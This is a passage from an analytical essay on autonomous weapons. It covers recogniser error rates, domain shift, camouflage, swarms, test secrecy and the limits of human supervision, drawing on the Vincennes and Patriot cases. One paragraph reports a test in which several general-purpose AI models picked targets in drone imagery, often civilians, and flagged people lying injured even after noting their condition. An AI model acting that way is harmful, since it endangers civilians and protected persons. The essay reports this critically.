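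People are even harder to describe. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. The two movements could look much alike in sensor data. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards enemy lines to get medical help, which a motion sensor might register as an advance. Civilians have no common appearance, because the law defines them as anyone who is not a combatant. In case of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian.

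Some people have therefore suggested that weapons should also recognise things they must not attack. Article 36 expresses such a profile as "x, unless the proximity of y or z", for example a vehicle's heat shape, unless the vehicle carries a medical emblem. This could prevent some terrible mistakes, but it reverses the legal presumption that anything not shown to be military is protected, because the software would protect only what engineers had listed. The emblem rule would not protect a family in an ordinary van. If soldiers learned that a red cross stops the enemy's munitions, some might paint one on a tank, which would endanger real ambulances.

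General-purpose AI models can interpret a much wider range of scenes, but they may not act on what they detect. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the AI testing company Vals AI, reports on a test in which several models were asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. When shown an image of people lying on the ground, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both noted this in their written reasoning, then reported a person below as instructed. Vals AI was mainly testing whether the models would refuse, so its results do not give an error rate for recognition. They suggest, however, that software can detect signs that people are hurt without treating them as a reason to stop.

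### Why a test score means little without the place

Even for tanks, a commander cannot tell from a test score alone how often the munition will be right. Suppose that its recogniser, the software that decides whether an object fits the profile, flags 95% of tanks and 1% of all other vehicles. If there are *T* tanks and *C* other vehicles in the area, the share of its flags that are right is

0.95*T* / (0.95*T* + 0.01*C*).

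The table applies this to two places and then raises the false-alarm rate in one of them to 5%, as bad weather might. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Place | Tanks | Other vehicles | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming valley, clear weather | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Front line, clear weather | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 99% |
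| Farming valley, bad weather | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The first two rows use the same recogniser. Its flags are almost always right on the front line, but about half of its flags in the valley are civilian vehicles, because there are many more civilian vehicles there to misidentify. Article 36 notes that for a weapon that strikes only once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on the number of civilian vehicles in the area.

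A manufacturer could truthfully report that the recogniser is 99% accurate in the valley in clear weather, because it classifies about 990 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But software that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate there, so accuracy is a poor guide wherever targets are rare. The commander needs separate detection and false-alarm rates, and needs the staff's estimate of the traffic to use them.

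The 1% may also be an average of very different error rates for different vehicles. The recogniser might wrongly flag one in every hundred vehicles of any kind, or it might flag none of 980 cars and all ten harvesters, which gives about the same average. In the second case, the munition would be quite safe in a town, where there are few harvesters, but very dangerous on a farm at harvest time.

### Tests outside the conditions of training

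False-alarm and detection rates both change from place to place. In 2021, a general, Daniel Simpson, described a US Air Force experiment that gave an early warning of this. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile using slanting views from one sensor. When it then searched for several missiles using a different sensor's views from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time. The 90% in the headline was the software's confidence in its answers, not its score in an earlier test. Simpson blamed the training data. He gave only rounded figures, so the episode is more useful as an example of the problem than as a measurement.

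*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) helps explain why performance falls. It covers software that identifies vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which can picture the ground at night and through cloud. Most of the work used *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. A neural network trained on two simple scenes named the right type in 96.8% of new images from those scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from three cluttered scenes that were not in its training. Guessing would give 2.5%.

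Shaya blanked out the vehicles and found that part of the problem was the background. When the training and test images came from the same mix of scenes, a network could name the right type 63.3% of the time from the background alone, because it had partly learned which vehicles had stood on which ground. In the unfamiliar scenes the background was misleading, and a network trained and tested on the vehicles alone did better, at 30.8%. A network already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

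Average accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. It was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away.

In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on 30 types of vehicle from two viewing angles and on the other ten from only one. When tested on those ten from the missing angle, 45° away, it identified only 9% of the images correctly and labeled 89.5% as one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle in training. It had no option to answer "unknown". If a munition's software were trained on tanks from above but on harvesters only from the roadside, it might similarly label a harvester seen from above as a tank.

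These percentages are not estimates for a real weapon. Telling 40 types of civilian vehicle apart is much harder than telling a tank from a car, and Shaya did not test the simpler task. The size of the drop between familiar and unfamiliar scenes matters more, because a commander who had seen only the 96.8% figure would have had no warning of it.

Tests on military footage also produced low scores. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran publicly available detectors on videos of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks, filmed in France and Norway. Some of the objects were small or partly behind trees. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, so 29.3% is not the share of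 its answers that were right. The measure can also be too harsh, since a detector might lose credit for drawing a box that leaves out a tank's barrel. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects filmed from the air. This footage is probably the closest match to what a circling munition's camera would record.

The researchers were using civilian software, so they had to put tanks and civilian cars into a single class, "vehicle". Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown whether a detector could tell a tank from a harvester. They concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

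An army also cannot assume that the best system in one test will be the best elsewhere. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of software that detects surface landmines, reports that the ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and unfamiliar locations. Larger models did not consistently maintain their performance better than smaller ones in unfamiliar locations.

### Camouflage, decoys and what has improved

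Recognition has improved where engineers have had suitable training images. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on only 24 photographs of each of 15 types of military vehicle. Its combined score for finding vehicles, locating them and naming their type was 86.6 out of 100 for vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. They then used an image generator to add branches, nets and other camouflage to the training photographs. The score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the detector did no worse on vehicles without camouflage.

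Synthetic images thus recovered a little under half of the loss, a substantial gain for a cheap method. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were easy to see and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90, the German Leopard 2 and the American M1A2, so confusing them could mean attacking a friendly tank.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones in combat can now recognise targets from about 1 km away on average, up from 300 metres, and from up to 2 km in the best conditions. CSIS adds that the software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Ukraine's defence ministry also claims that its system distinguishes real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press.

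Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, was less positive. According to Air Force Times, he told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were all camouflaged. He considered it effective in large offensives where the targets are in the open. The two accounts could both be true, because software can spot some decoys better than a tired soldier and still miss most of the tanks under nets. Matviyuk also said that an operator always orders the final strike.

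The same report cites Pentagon data from 2024 on Maven, the American programme that identifies objects in images. Maven was right about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in poor conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were right 84% of the time. These figures are old for such a fast-changing field, but they are still useful because they compare the software with people, who also make mistakes.

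The enemy also adapts. In 2026 Russian forces painted vehicles with bright stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory explains that the paint makes the vehicles look unlike the images the software learned from. He expects any particular pattern to have a "brief shelf life", because engineers can retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Until they do, munitions in storage or in the air still have the old software.

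Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, which is a military problem more than a humanitarian one. But it also pushes engineers to loosen the target profile to cover camouflaged tanks, and a looser profile usually causes more false alarms. The enemy can also cause false alarms deliberately with decoys, such as inflatable tanks with heaters inside, which are inexpensive and can be placed wherever the enemy chooses.

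### Opaque models

Most autonomous weapons in service follow fixed rules. An air-defence system, for example, fires if an incoming object's speed and path fall within set limits, and an officer can read those limits. With machine learning, the ICRC explains, engineers supply examples and the software builds its own model from them, so neither the developer nor the user knows exactly what it has learned.

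False alarms are hard to predict just by thinking about them because, according to Article 36, the objects that trigger them may have no similarity to the target that a person could perceive. A careful officer might list harvesters, bulldozers and tracked diggers as things a weapon could mistake for a tank, but never think of a barn roof with a certain pattern of shadows.

The ICRC concludes that an army cannot lawfully use a weapon if its design prevents the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output. However, a commander might be able to predict from thorough tests how a recogniser will behave in the valley without being able to explain why. Nobody could interpret Shaya's network, but the experiment with the blanked-out vehicles still showed that it relied on the background. The ICRC's objection is therefore strongest where the tests are few or come from places very different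 from the valley.

### Learning after activation

An opaque model need not change during use, since engineers normally train a recogniser before installing it with fixed settings. If a weapon went on learning after activation, its target profile might come to differ from the one the commander approved. For example, if the munitions found several tanks parked among hay bales, their software might begin to treat bales as a sign of a tank. Article 36 argues that the commander could not have made a reasonable legal judgement about such a weapon, because the judgement would concern a profile that no longer applied, and there is no good answer to this objection if the weapon is unsupervised.

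Article 36 does not object to changing profiles between missions, provided that someone has approved the new profile for that weapon and the commander understands it. Meeting these conditions may be the harder problem in practice. CSIS says that recognition software needs continuous updates with fresh data to stay accurate as the enemy adapts. Suppose an army updates its software every two weeks but takes two months to test a new version properly. It then has to choose between tested software that does not recognise the latest camouflage and newer software that does but has an unknown false alarm rate.

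### Swarms

A swarm is a group of weapons that exchange data and adjust to one another. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which arises from how the weapons interact and which no one designed into any of them.

Even a simple rule for how munitions share data can greatly change the chance of a mistaken strike. Suppose ten munitions each have a 1% chance of mistaking a particular harvester for a tank, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough for a strike, the chance of a strike on the harvester is 9.6%. If at least two munitions have to agree, it falls to 0.4%. A test of a single munition would give the 1% figure but would not predict either result. In reality the errors would not be independent, because all ten munitions run the same software, so requiring two to agree would give less protection than these numbers suggest.

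The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a swarm if its behaviour can only be described in probabilities, and concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This goes too far as a general argument, because gunners also rely on probabilities to estimate where shells will land, but they have test firings to support their estimates. A swarm's behaviour depends on how many munitions are still flying, which of them can communicate and what each has detected, and testers could try only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

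### Who gets to see the test data

Article 36 does not expect commanders to know the exact sensor values that trigger a strike, so commanders depend on testers to tell them which objects will trigger one. If testers try an engine-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles, they cannot properly tell the commander that it attacks nothing else.

Armed forces have good reason to keep test results secret. An enemy who learned that a recogniser fails on tanks under nets would cover more tanks with nets. But secrecy can also keep the results from allies, legislators, independent researchers and sometimes the soldiers who use the weapon. The Maven figures became public through a press report. The military videos that Liezenga and colleagues used are available only to members of a European research consortium. This restriction made the test fairer, since no public model could have been trained on the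 videos, but it also means outsiders cannot repeat the test or check whether the footage resembles the places where they might fight.

Suppliers may hold back information for commercial reasons. American procurement rules generally give the government narrower rights in software that a company developed at its own expense. A company could deliver a working recogniser with a summary score and keep the training images and detailed test records. The army would then know that the recogniser finds 95% of tanks, but not whether anyone had tested it on a harvester. The army could ask for the records in the contract, though this may raise the price or deter some suppliers. The contracts are often confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how common the problem is.

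Testers could give commanders much of this information without revealing the software. For each version, they could provide a short list of objects that trigger the weapon, objects that do not, and objects they have not tested. A commander who saw that harvesters were untested would know enough to keep the munition out of the valley.

### What testing, thresholds and narrow profiles can do

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that these are ordinary engineering problems. Engineers can test a recogniser more widely, make the weapon hold fire when the recogniser's confidence is low, and narrow the target profile.

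The most convincing part of this reply is the case for narrow profiles. Suppose engineers tighten the munition's profile so that it detects only 80% of tanks but flags just 0.1% of other vehicles. In the valley in clear weather, 89% of its flags would then be right, compared with 49% before. It would miss 20% of tanks instead of 5%, which a commander might gladly accept. If bad weather again raised the false-alarm rate fivefold, only 62% of flags would be right, so the weather would still matter a great deal.

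The usefulness of a confidence threshold depends on how well the software's confidence matches its accuracy. If the recogniser is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, the commander can choose a threshold sensibly, and Schmitt's proposal of a minimum probability would work as intended. In the Air Force experiment, the software reported high confidence while it was mostly wrong, so a threshold might have stopped very few of its errors. Shaya suggests a safeguard that does not rely on the software's confidence. The system's viewing angle is always available to it, so it can refer an image to an analyst when the training data contain nothing from a similar angle. A munition with no radio link could hold its fire instead.

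The ICRC points out that nobody can test every possible input and output, or even know what share of the possible outputs a test has covered. Testing also takes many more examples when targets are rare. For 99% of its flags in the valley to be right, the original recogniser would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The vehicles and places would have to be as varied as those the weapon might encounter. Repeated pictures of the same few cars would not be enough, because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost duplicates.

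A useful test would therefore take place somewhere that isn't in the training data. Ukraine has done part of this testing, according to its Ministry of Defence in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Drones from seven companies each had to fly 2 km, detect a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. That measures whether a drone can find its target. To measure false alarms, testers would put tractors, harvesters, buses and friendly armour on the same road and record every object that triggered a simulated strike.

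*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, lists a broader set of requirements that such tests could cover, including keeping false alarms low in cluttered scenes and coping with unfamiliar types of target, different sensors, jamming and deliberate deception. A separate team could play the enemy, using its own paint and decoys. The testers would report results for each kind of object and each kind of weather, test swarms as complete groups, and repeat the important parts after every software update.

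They would also need something to compare the results with. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that a system's users have as much say as its developers and testers in how much testing is enough, and that users will judge the system against how well the task was done before AI. For the munition, a fair comparison would be with the results of a drone operator searching for tanks on the same road in the same weather.

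If the munition's false alarm rate stayed very low across many new places, the case for using it against tanks would be strong, even if nobody could explain how its recogniser works. But if the rate varied widely between valleys that looked alike to the staff, the commander could not rely on the average and would have to test the munition in very similar terrain or choose another weapon.

Staged tests cannot establish whether a weapon's target description matches what the commander means when the targets are people. Software could recognise all of a hundred staged surrenders and still miss a real one, because soldiers under fire may surrender in ways that nobody thought to stage.

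## Whether commanders and operators can use the information they receive

Suppose an operator watches the video from the munition over the valley and can call off any strike. The software labels a vehicle as a tank and gives the operator eight seconds to object. The vehicle is actually a tracked harvester, which anyone would recognise after studying the picture for half a minute. The video shows enough to save the driver, but the operator may still let the strike go ahead.

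In its 2019 study, the ICRC says that a supervisor needs an understanding of the situation, enough time and a means to intervene. A radio link provides only the means to intervene. The operator may be watching eleven other munitions, or a civilian object such as a harvester may appear on screen as a small blur beside a large red label. If the software has been right fifty times in a row, the operator may hardly look at the image. The ICRC also mentions a "moral buffer", the distance people may feel from a killing when a machine comes between them and the victim.

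### Fast and slow reasoning

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) describes two kinds of human reasoning. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who then chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, took the distinction from psychology, where it is long established. *Automatic* reasoning is fast and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. *Deliberative* reasoning is slower and needs attention and memory, so stress or pressure to answer quickly easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and overriding it takes effort.

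Sharkey describes four dangers of automatic reasoning in someone who supervises weapons. People who reason this way suppress doubt, so an ambiguous shape looks like a tank. They infer causes and intentions that aren't there, so people loading rakes onto a truck may seem to be loading rifles. They favour whatever someone has already suggested, including a computer's choice of target. They also ignore missing evidence. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, when a quick look around would show a wolf hunting his goats.

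The amount of deliberation depends on how people and software divide the work, which Sharkey sorts into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without a person.

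Sharkey regards the first level as ideal, accepts the second if the person has enough time and few distractions, and rejects the other three. His evidence against approval (level 3) is an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. Sharkey considers a veto (level 4) worse because the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing, which reverses the law's presumption in favour of civilians.

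The account explains why eight seconds may be too little for the operator over the valley, but it does not show that more time is enough. The staff who watched the white car in Kabul had about eight hours, and they used much of that time to collect support for a mistaken belief. Sharkey's rule would also forbid the veto that ships' crews rely on against fast missiles.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

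On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf with 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous strike. But the ship's computers recorded what the instruments showed, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew believed. The table is based on the timeline in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

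| Minutes after detection (approximate) | Distance (nautical miles) | True altitude (feet) | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | Just after take-off | The radar detected the aircraft |
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reported a possible F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer called out "possible" commercial aircraft |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain held fire while the crew sent more warnings |
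| 6 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator began to report a descent |
| 7 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launched two missiles |

The aircraft had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport which both airliners and Iranian fighters used. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel over. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The captain was mostly watching the boats. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing the aircraft described as a threat.

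The F-14 report was based on wrong data. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that read identification signals did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds, the device kept reading signals from around the airport. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's main system never linked that code to the airliner, which was transmitting a different code.

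The altitude data, by contrast, were right. The consoles showed the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. Yet the operator who passed information to the command team reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Investigators could not fully explain this. He may have confused altitude with distance, or interpreted the numbers to fit his belief that the aircraft was an F-14. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

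Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. The first came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered the warnings. The crew also had airline timetables, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge an officer's correct suggestion that the aircraft was commercial, but the warning did not change the outcome.

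The crew's version might have been accepted without the recordings. The ship's report put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Investigators traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling. Crowe also said in his first public account that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

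### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system can classify incoming objects and either recommend engaging them or engage them itself. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification request, got no answer and fired. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the mistake to several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's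 identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, and its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of other air traffic.

Unlike the altitude displayed on the Vincennes, the missile symbol was wrong, so the crew could not have corrected the error by reading the screen more carefully. They needed an independent source of information or more time. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have seemed reckless if the missile had been real. Sharkey uses the Patriot cases to illustrate the danger of giving operators only a short time to veto an attack. The British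 inquiry describes a crew that chose to launch, which is closer to the level of control he describes in which a human must approve the attack.

In the other case, the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Less is publicly known about what that crew saw. Before both errors, operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report. That knowledge did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. A general who asked for the study was worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained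 mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

The crews also worked in conditions that made false alarms likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Even if the system had misclassified only one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which two hit friendly aircraft. A crew that always trusted the system's classifications would have been right in nine of those 11 engagements, often enough for the trust to seem justified.

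### Experiments on trust in the machine

Experiments can show how often people follow a machine's bad advice (automation bias), at least in simple tasks, while reports on disasters cannot. Experiments also measure the opposite, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from a human analyst or an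 AI algorithm, and participants read that this adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge can make people overconfident.

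This is useful evidence about who follows advice, but changing an answer does not by itself show bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), examined wrong advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

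The cadets also considered how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, as a sensible supervisor should. They changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing, whereas this made almost no difference to the young members of the public. The study cannot show that military training caused this difference, because the cadets were also volunteers, took the test three years later, knew more about AI and were much better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against 52%.

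The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their aversion to it. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a correct answer in those rounds would count as having rejected correct advice.

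These experiments are a poor guide to how a supervisor with a veto would behave, for two reasons. First, participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the missile symbol first and had no earlier judgement of their own to defend. Second, the experiments measured only the error of acting on bad advice, but the operator over the valley would err by failing to act when the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such omissions.

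### One operator and many weapons

Armed forces want one person to supervise many drones, partly because each strike by small attack drones in Ukraine still takes three to six people. If each drone marks a possible target once every ten minutes on average, and a proper check takes 30 seconds, one operator could supervise 20 drones as long as the targets came up at evenly spaced times. In practice the drones would mark targets at random times, and the operator would sometimes have several to check at once.

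With 12 munitions, the operator would be busy 60% of the time, and a marked target would wait about 23 seconds on average before the operator looked at it. With 16 munitions, a third more, the operator would be busy 80% of the time and the average wait would rise to a minute. If each munition strikes after eight seconds unless someone objects, many strikes would happen before the operator had seen the target.

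*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and their awareness of the situation were significantly worse. The paper suggests that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

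Better software can raise the number of robots one person can supervise. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2024), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a field exercise in which one person directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots. The person's estimated workload often passed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions still succeeded. But directing a swarm is different from checking each of its targets. A commander can use one instruction to send 50 drones to search a village, but cannot properly examine 50 pictures from them in the next minute.

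### Training, displays and delay

Training is the most common recommendation. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more control over the system, with new software and displays to support this, and Hawley quotes the Board's call for exercises that contain "unbriefed surprises". This makes sense, because a crew whose drills include only real missiles has never practised recognising a false alarm. The West Point results are encouraging, but they compare different groups of people and do not measure the effect of a course. The results from nine countries also suggest some caution, because if people with a little knowledge of AI follow it most readily, an hour's introduction might do more harm than good.

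After the Vincennes inquiry, the Navy planned to change the displays. The investigators had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, which would make the right data harder to misread, and a way to make the identification device follow the selected aircraft, which would prevent the wrong data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary also announced psychological testing for operators. The case for the display changes is strong because each one addresses a documented error. But a clearer display would have done little for the Patriot crew, because the symbol they saw would still have been false.

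A display can also show how uncertain the software is. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, where a computer advised them on dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the computer's current confidence in its advice stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall accuracy, and were more likely to reverse their decisions after bad advice. This is good evidence from skilled people under pressure. But the benefit depends on the confidence figure reflecting how likely the advice is to be right, and the Air Force's targeting software reported high confidence while being mostly wrong.

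*Explanations* have a worse record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people answered questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the valley, the software might add "tracks, hot engine, gun barrel" to its label. The first two would be true, and a hurried operator might then mistake the harvester's unloading pipe for a gun.

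Slower operation gives people time to deliberate but does not make them do so. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that forced people to think, such as making them decide before they saw the AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 people, the forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice. People also liked those designs least, so military crews might switch them off or click through them.

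Delay can also put forces at risk. Spending another 30 seconds checking a parked tank may do no harm, but a ship's crew that waits 30 seconds for a second opinion on a missile may be killed. The remedy therefore suits the munition in the valley much better than air defences, where armed forces have the most experience of supervision and where Bode and Watts found that the standard of control was falling.

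### The case for good automation

Defenders of automation can point out that people, not computers, made the worst mistake on the Vincennes. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on data from Aegis, the ship's combat system. According to the US Department of Defense report, Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but could not identify its type. The report does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian airliner. The system could have corrected the crew's mistake about altitude, but a person still had to identify the aircraft.

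Patriot also did well against ballistic missiles, the Army's main use for it. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine engagements with them successes and the ninth a probable success. No crew could have calculated those intercepts by hand. Automating the calculations can free people to ask whether an object coming from the direction of a friendly base is really a missile.

A very reliable machine may be safer even if people stop checking it properly. A review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But the total number of mistakes could fall. Suppose one recogniser is wrong in 10% of cases and its wary operators catch 70% of the errors, while another is wrong in 1% of cases and its trusting operators catch only 20%.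 The first would lead to mistaken strikes in 3% of cases and the second in 0.8%. An army should prefer the second, but it should not claim that the operators are the reason it is safer.

Whether automation improves human judgement depends on what people do with the time it saves. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit of 20 people using the targeting software Maven matched a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 war. If those 20 people checked 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. If they checked 100, each would get more than two hours. Commanders under pressure may choose the larger number. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* argues, without giving figures, that this has happened so far, with more attacks and "scant human evaluation". It calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until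 they have agreed on rules. The danger is real, but it comes from the number of attacks that commanders demand, which they could limit without giving up the software.

### How to measure what supervision adds

An army that relies on supervisors should know how many mistaken strikes they prevent and how many lawful ones they stop by mistake. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are mistaken. Supervisors who catch 40% of the mistaken strikes prevent 20 of them. If they also stop 5% of the other 950, they block about 48 lawful strikes. A commander might accept that trade-off for a weapon operating over a village but not for one defending a ship against missiles. Without both figures, an army that knows a person supervises the weapon still has little idea how much protection that person provides.

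A field trial could test whether operators can use the information they receive, using recordings from unarmed test flights over real roads. Operators would watch the same recordings, but with eight seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes to object to a strike, and with one, four or 12 munitions to monitor. Some would see the software's label for a target immediately, and others only after making their own judgement. Testers would compare the results with what the weapon would have struck on its own. They would also corrupt the data in some trials and leave it correct but hard to read in others, because an operator who notices a misread altitude may still be unable to tell that a symbol is false.

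Operators should not know when a test is coming. People who expect a mistake every few minutes look for it, but a crew may go weeks without a real error. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real luggage. An army could similarly insert occasional false targets into long, uneventful exercises, provided the system could not fire at them.

Trials cannot reproduce the fear on the Vincennes, so armed forces would also need combat records that include what the operator saw, for how long, and whether the operator objected. Any random sample for investigators should include strikes that operators stopped as well as those that went ahead, because only the stopped strikes can show when an operator saved civilians. If operators with eight seconds to act rarely stopped a mistaken strike in either the trials or the records, then even with good information on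 the screen, an army could not count their veto as a serious precaution.

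## Whether limits on use can make up for missing information

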